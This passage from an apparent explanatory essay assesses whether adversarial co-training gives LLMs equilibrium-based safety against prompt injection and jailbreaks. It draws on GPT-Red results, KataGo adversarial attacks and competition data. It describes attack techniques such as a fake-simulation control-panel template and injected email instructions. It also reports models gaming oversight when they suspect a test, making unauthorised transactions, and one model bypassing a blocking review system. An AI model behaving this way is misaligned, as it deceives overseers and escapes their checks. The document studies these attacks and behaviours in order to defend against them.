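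This is evidence against the kind of cycling in matching pennies, where an attacker that has adapted to the latest defender does worse against an older one. It is weaker evidence about exploitability. Each cell of the grid gives the success rate of one known attacker, so the highest rate against a defender is a lower bound on the strongest possible attacker's success rate. If some defender could resist every attack and still finish its tasks, that rate is also a lower bound on exploitability. The grid gives no upper bound, because all its attackers came from the same run and may have missed the same attacks.

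### GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks

Alongside its ordinary training, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on a set of attacks that GPT-Red had generated. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most robust model against prompt injection at the time. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to each model since GPT-5.2.

Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out everything involving coding agents, and one dataset from each type of task, such as web search. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, but a determined attacker would still have plenty of opportunities to succeed.

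GPT-5.6 did better on two other tests. It resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 public competition, after Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading mistake. They also had GPT-Red create new attacks against each recent model in similar scenarios, letting it test and revise them. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model generation, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

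The competition result is the weakest of these as evidence about equilibrium, because the attacks were fixed in advance and their authors never saw GPT-5.6. The test with GPT-Red is better, since GPT-Red could adapt its prompts to the model it was attacking. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test doesn't show how well it resists an unfamiliar attacker. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. Researchers have done this with programs that play Go, and the defenders did badly.

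### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go should be an easy case for adversarial training. It is zero-sum, the rules determine the winner exactly, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The defender doesn't have to balance safety against helpfulness. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

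Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy that it could query but whose weights it couldn't read. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

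Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

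The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo only by exploiting one weakness that ordinary self-play had never exposed. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. After further training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different form of the same trick.

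Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was causing the blind spot. New adversaries beat all three:

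| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Same version, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
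| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment is the closest to co-training. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. Both sides could also beat opponents from all earlier rounds, much like the later attackers in GPT-Red's grid. Yet the separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games against the last defender using less than 5% of that defender's training compute. Later models can therefore consistently beat earlier ones and still be highly exploitable.

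The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat, which made those defenders look robust, but the ninth adversary beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

The defences helped at deeper search. The adversary that won 81% at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly carried over to deeper search. Attacks also took more compute at high levels of search. But the defenders had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, and most of the new adversaries still used some version of the ring, which a human novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation.

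The need for computing power was a major obstacle. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist them, so nine rounds covered only a small sample of possible attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest less compute-intensive ways of finding attacks and population methods such as PSRO, which they did not test.

They also propose measuring robustness by the compute needed to train a successful adversary, which is easier to estimate than exploitability. A developer could do this for a language model by plotting the success rates of newly trained attackers against the compute used to train them. The success rates would still be lower bounds on exploitability, but the plot would show how much compute an attacker needs to reach them.

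## Whether equilibrium guarantees hold in open-ended attack spaces

Earlier sections set out proofs that a defender at equilibrium is safe. A developer who wants to conclude that a released model is safe needs five premises:

1. The game has an equilibrium.
2. Training finds it, or gets close.
3. The game contains the attacks that matter.
4. The judge scores answers correctly.
5. Conditions after release match those in the game.

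According to La Malfa and colleagues, a model at a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed to respond safely only "within the settings of the game". The Go experiments give good reason to doubt that training gets close to an equilibrium, even in a game with exact rules. Language models present a further difficulty because nobody can list everything an attacker might type.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

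A limit on prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. If answers also have a maximum length, the game is finite. Von Neumann's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in the zero-sum case, and Nash proved in 1950 that finite general-sum games have one too.

Testing can't confirm that a defender has reached equilibrium, because there are too many possible prompts to try. A computer that tried 10^18 prompts a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^36. A proof could avoid trying every prompt, but so far proofs are easy only for trivial defenders, such as a program that always returns the same refusal.

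A game in which the players have unlimited options may have no equilibrium. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) give an example in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*. Alice and Bob each write down a natural number, and the larger number wins. Suppose Alice picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If Bob writes 11, he loses only when Alice's number is larger, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. Whatever probabilities Alice uses, Bob can find a number that beats her almost every time, and Alice can do the same to Bob. Neither can guarantee any positive chance of winning, whereas in a game with a value their guaranteed chances would add up to 1.

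A security contest has this form if a service screens prompts up to some length and any longer attack gets through. If prompts have a maximum length, the service can screen up to that length, but otherwise the attacker can always write something longer.

Hanneke and colleagues identify exactly when this problem arises in a large class of win-or-lose games. Their condition uses two definitions:

- A game has an *infinite triangular subgame* if one player has actions a₁, a₂, … and the other has actions b₁, b₂, … such that b_j beats a_i exactly when i ≤ j. A *subgame* here is what remains when each player may use only some of its actions, which is unrelated to the subgames in subgame-perfect equilibrium.
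- The *VC dimension* is the largest number n of the second player's actions for which the first player's actions produce all 2^n possible patterns of wins and losses.

The theorem is that if a win-or-lose game has a finite VC dimension, the minimax equality holds in all its subgames if and only if it has no infinite triangular subgame. The equality is

inf_P sup_Q E[val(a, b)] = sup_Q inf_P E[val(a, b)],

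where P and Q are the players' mixed strategies and val is 1 if the second player wins and 0 otherwise. The larger-number game has a VC dimension of 1, so the infinite triangle is its only problem.

The equality uses inf and sup instead of min and max because a game can have a value without having an optimal strategy. In another of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, Alice picks a natural number and Bob wins only by guessing it. If Alice picks uniformly at random from the first N numbers, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N. She can always do better by raising N, but she can never reach 1. The lack of an optimal strategy is harmless in practice, since a service that uses a secret random number to authenticate instructions only needs N to be very large.

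A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights can take at most 2^(112 billion) different forms. Suppose each form always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and the judge labels every answer safe or unsafe. The VC dimension is then at most 112 billion. An infinite triangle would require infinitely many different defenders, so the theorem implies that the game has a value even if prompts can be arbitrarily long. But the value may be poor for the defender, because every model of that size might have serious weaknesses.

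### What a test without failures shows

A developer can't check every prompt but can sample attacks and count failures. Suppose the defender resists all of 10,000 independently drawn attacks. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.0003, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. For n attacks with no failures, the bound is about 3/n.

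A rate of 0.03% would still mean up to 300 failures in a million attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to predict such rare failures in large deployments. It estimates the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries tested. The growth is regular enough to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times that number.

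*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above a given threshold. If a share F of queries are at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − F^n, which is 63% when F = 99.9% and n = 1,000. The paper tests its forecasts on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), using 30% of them to predict the risk in the other 70%.

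All these results depend on the distribution the queries were drawn from. If one prompt in a billion defeats the defender, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows such a prompt can send it every time. The sampling bound therefore doesn't limit exploitability, which depends on the worst prompt rather than the average over a distribution. Training with a penalised attacker widens this gap, because that attacker hardly ever sends prompts that are unlikely under its reference model.

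### Attacks that the game leaves out

A guarantee against a set of attacks also holds against any subset of it, because removing options from an attacker can't hurt the defender. The guarantee can fail when the attacker gains new options. Suppose a new family of attacks, D, gets past both checks in the two-check game. The security strategy c = 3/4 still has zero exploitability in the original game and limits the loss from A and B to 0.75, but the developer loses 2 to every D attack, whatever the value of c.

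When training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker alter one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files, such as the one in which a user stores standing instructions for a coding agent. They chose these limits to represent a realistic attacker, but a real one might plant text in both an email and a web page, or get access to a file that the developer assumed was safe. Wallace and colleagues also point out that models' attack surfaces grow as the models gain capabilities and uses.

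New tools can enlarge the game quickly. An agent with 20 tools can make about 10 trillion (20^10) different sequences of ten tool calls. If it gets one more tool, about 39% of the possible ten-call sequences will include that tool and so did not exist in the earlier game. Most of these new sequences will be useless to an attacker, and a well-trained defender may handle the rest correctly, but an equilibrium of the earlier game guarantees nothing about them. New file types and longer tasks also enlarge the game. Kim and colleagues add that it is unclear how to represent weaknesses that involve several linked steps as targets in a security game.

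### Errors by the judge

An equilibrium defender is optimal under the judge's scores, so errors in those scores limit the guarantee. If the judge's score is always within δ of the true reward, each player's average reward and the value of the game are also off by at most δ. The defender's true exploitability can therefore exceed the exploitability calculated from the judge's scores by at most 2δ.

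This bound requires δ to be the judge's largest error over all possible exchanges, which may be far larger than its average error. With rewards between −1 and 1, a judge that gives the opposite score in one exchange in 1,000 has an average error of only 0.002 but a largest error of 2. The bound then allows an extra exploitability of 4, which is more than the range of rewards. Training can also make rare errors common, because a defender earns more whenever it finds a harmful answer that the judge accepts.

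Judging errors also affect tests. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, 10,000 attacks without a recorded failure put an upper bound of about 0.06% on the failure rate, instead of 0.03%.

Prompt injections are often easier to judge than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether an agent took a forbidden action. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such checks in a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, and every score had to be above 7 for the attack to succeed. The researchers based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

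Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, but only 24% to 46% of those attempts also passed the judge of the final reply, which the competition required for success. A leaked password harms the user whether or not the agent mentions it, so the competition's headline rates understate how often attackers got the agent to take the harmful action.

Developers can reduce judging errors by having people review difficult cases. In the 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants could appeal to human experts against automated decisions. Nasr and colleagues manually checked that their successful attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring system. Neither approach would be practical for every exchange in a large training run.

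### When conditions after release are different

The same model can be robust in one product and weak in another. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. An equilibrium result for the coding environment would not have revealed the weakness in the graphical interface.

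Instructions also affect how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled them better on the company's own website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Other companies that build products on the model may use different instructions.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes *oversight gaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. If a defender is careful only when it suspects a test, its training and evaluation scores will overstate its safety. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in a few planted scenarios doesn't show that the model would respect every restriction elsewhere.

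### Results against outside attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences that had seemed nearly perfect, and most failed against attackers who adapted to them. Two large competitions tested production models against people using varied attack methods.

Over the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 competition, all 22 models eventually broke their rules on all 44 target behaviours. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation.

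Dziemian and colleagues' competition covered only indirect attacks and required concealment in nearly every scenario. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

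Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, growth should have slowed. But participants could reword a successful attack and submit it again, so the steady growth doesn't prove that they kept finding new weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This claim is too strong, because those conditions helped attackers but didn't limit how good an attacker could be. In scenarios from the same competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had.

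More recent models do much better. The table shows attack success in tests that the developers reported in 2026.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per query | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's injections, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
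| Gray Swan's injections, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's September 2026 system card, and the third from the refusal rates in OpenAI's account of Astra's development. The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, which ran both competitions, supplied attacks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, but the two rows may not use the same version of its benchmark.

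OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so GPT-Red's attacks don't show how well Astra resists an unfamiliar attacker. The same is true of GPT-5.6. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, selected from competitions in early 2026, are a better test of generalisation, but a new competition against Astra would probably produce a higher attack success rate.

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 also resisted attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. By the same 3/n rule, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% over similar scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection has improved. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

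### The case that co-training could still be enough

Supporters of co-training can accept that no equilibrium covers every possible prompt and still expect the method to work. Most of the 10^500 possible prompts are nonsense, and successful attacks share a lot of structure. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies. One template, which tells the agent that it is in a simulation and provides a fake control panel, accounted for 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A defender that learns to recognise the template could block a very large number of prompts.

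Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Training against attacks that beat the strongest available defender should therefore also cover many simpler ones.

There is also direct evidence of generalisation. GPT-5.6 resisted many, though far from all, of GPT-Red's attacks in domains that OpenAI had held out of training. OpenAI also tested Astra against conversational attackers that were "quite different" from those used in training and could adjust to the model's replies. Astra did better than earlier models even when OpenAI counted a test as passed only if the model resisted every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues found that models with similar general ability differed widely in robustness, which suggests that developers can improve robustness through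 training without waiting for more capable models.

A defence doesn't need to be perfect if attacks cost more than they earn. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns $5 from each victim. The attacker loses money if the developer blocks the attack before it reaches 2,000 victims. Co-training could raise the cost of finding an attack, and monitoring could shorten how long it works.

This is a reasonable case for co-training, but its conclusion differs from that of the equilibrium theorems. A shared template also helps attackers, because one discovery can work against many products. In the example, an attack that works on 10,000 people earns $50,000. Some attackers also care more about getting a single dangerous answer or reaching a particular victim than about the cost. Nasr and colleagues contrast problems that are too hard for any existing computer, as in cryptography, with defences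 that fail after a few days on ordinary hardware. Nobody has shown that finding a successful prompt is hard in the cryptographic sense.

The held-out results also cover only the domains and attackers that the developer thought to hold out. They are some evidence that a model will resist a new kind of attack, but they do not bound its failure rate. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and according to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

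### Claims about a stated attacker and budget

A developer could replace "safe at equilibrium" with a measured claim about a specified attacker. For example, it might report that an attacker newly trained against the finished model, with 100 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 of 1,000 scenarios. The success rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1% for similar scenarios. To make the claim meaningful, the developer would also state:

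- the attacker's starting model and training compute
- what the attacker can see and alter
- how many final attempts it gets
- the judge and its estimated error rate
- whether the test includes filters and other safeguards outside the model

OpenAI's multi-turn tests already follow part of this format by reporting results at different attacker budgets. A success rate reported this way is still only a lower bound on the strongest attacker's success rate, but other researchers can try to beat it with the same budget, which they can't do with a claim that training has converged.

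The list needs to include the safeguards because they can greatly change the result. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both figures are useful, since the first describes the trained model and the second describes the product users receive.

### Bounds for a declared class of attacks

A developer can test every attack in a small enough class. For example, a thousand templates combined with 10,000 harmful goals give 10 million prompts, which an automated system could send to the model. If the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, the result would be exact for that class, apart from errors by the judge.

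A sampling test can also cover attackers who differ from the test distribution by a limited amount. Let μ(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test, ρ(x) its probability under the real attacker, and f(x) the chance that it succeeds. If ρ(x) is at most K times μ(x) for every prompt, then

Σ_x ρ(x) f(x) ≤ K Σ_x μ(x) f(x).

The real attacker's success rate is therefore at most K times the rate in the test. After 10,000 attacks without a failure, the bound is 0.3% for K = 10 and 30% for K = 1,000. Above K ≈ 3,300, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the success rate.

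This gives a guarantee against the penalised attackers that some co-training methods use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best such attacker makes no prompt more than about 22,000 times more likely than its reference model does, so K is about 22,000. To limit the attacker's success rate to 1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 6.6 million prompts from the reference model with no failures, which is a lot but feasible. This test would not cover an outsider who always sends a prompt to which the reference model assigns a probability of 10⁻¹², because K would then be a trillion.

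### Limits on what a successful attack can do

The most general guarantee comes from restricting the agent's actions instead of listing prompts. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds, but a separate payment program rejects any refund above $50 and stops paying after $500 in a day. No prompt or series of prompts can make the agent pay out more than $500 a day. The developer therefore has a worst-case bound on this loss without solving the game.

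*Information-flow control* applies the same idea to data. A program labels each piece of information with its source and keeps that label on anything derived from the information. For example, it can then block an agent from emailing private files to an address that came from an untrusted web page. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling their actions.

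The program that enforces the limit has to be outside the model. In OpenAI's tests of agents on ambiguous workplace tasks, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not eliminate them. An external check also has to be secure. In another test, after a second model blocked the agent's command, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the poorly configured review system in 0.3% of runs, while Astra did not try to bypass it.

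Even when an agent's actions are limited, an attacker can misuse an action that the agent needs for its job. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the injected text tells an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. A rule against marking emails as read would prevent this but would make the assistant less useful.

In a jailbreak, the harmful output is usually the answer itself, so there may be no later action to block. The developer can restrict who gets certain kinds of help, as OpenAI does by making Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. For other accounts, protection still depends on the model and its filters recognising a harmful request, however the attacker words it.
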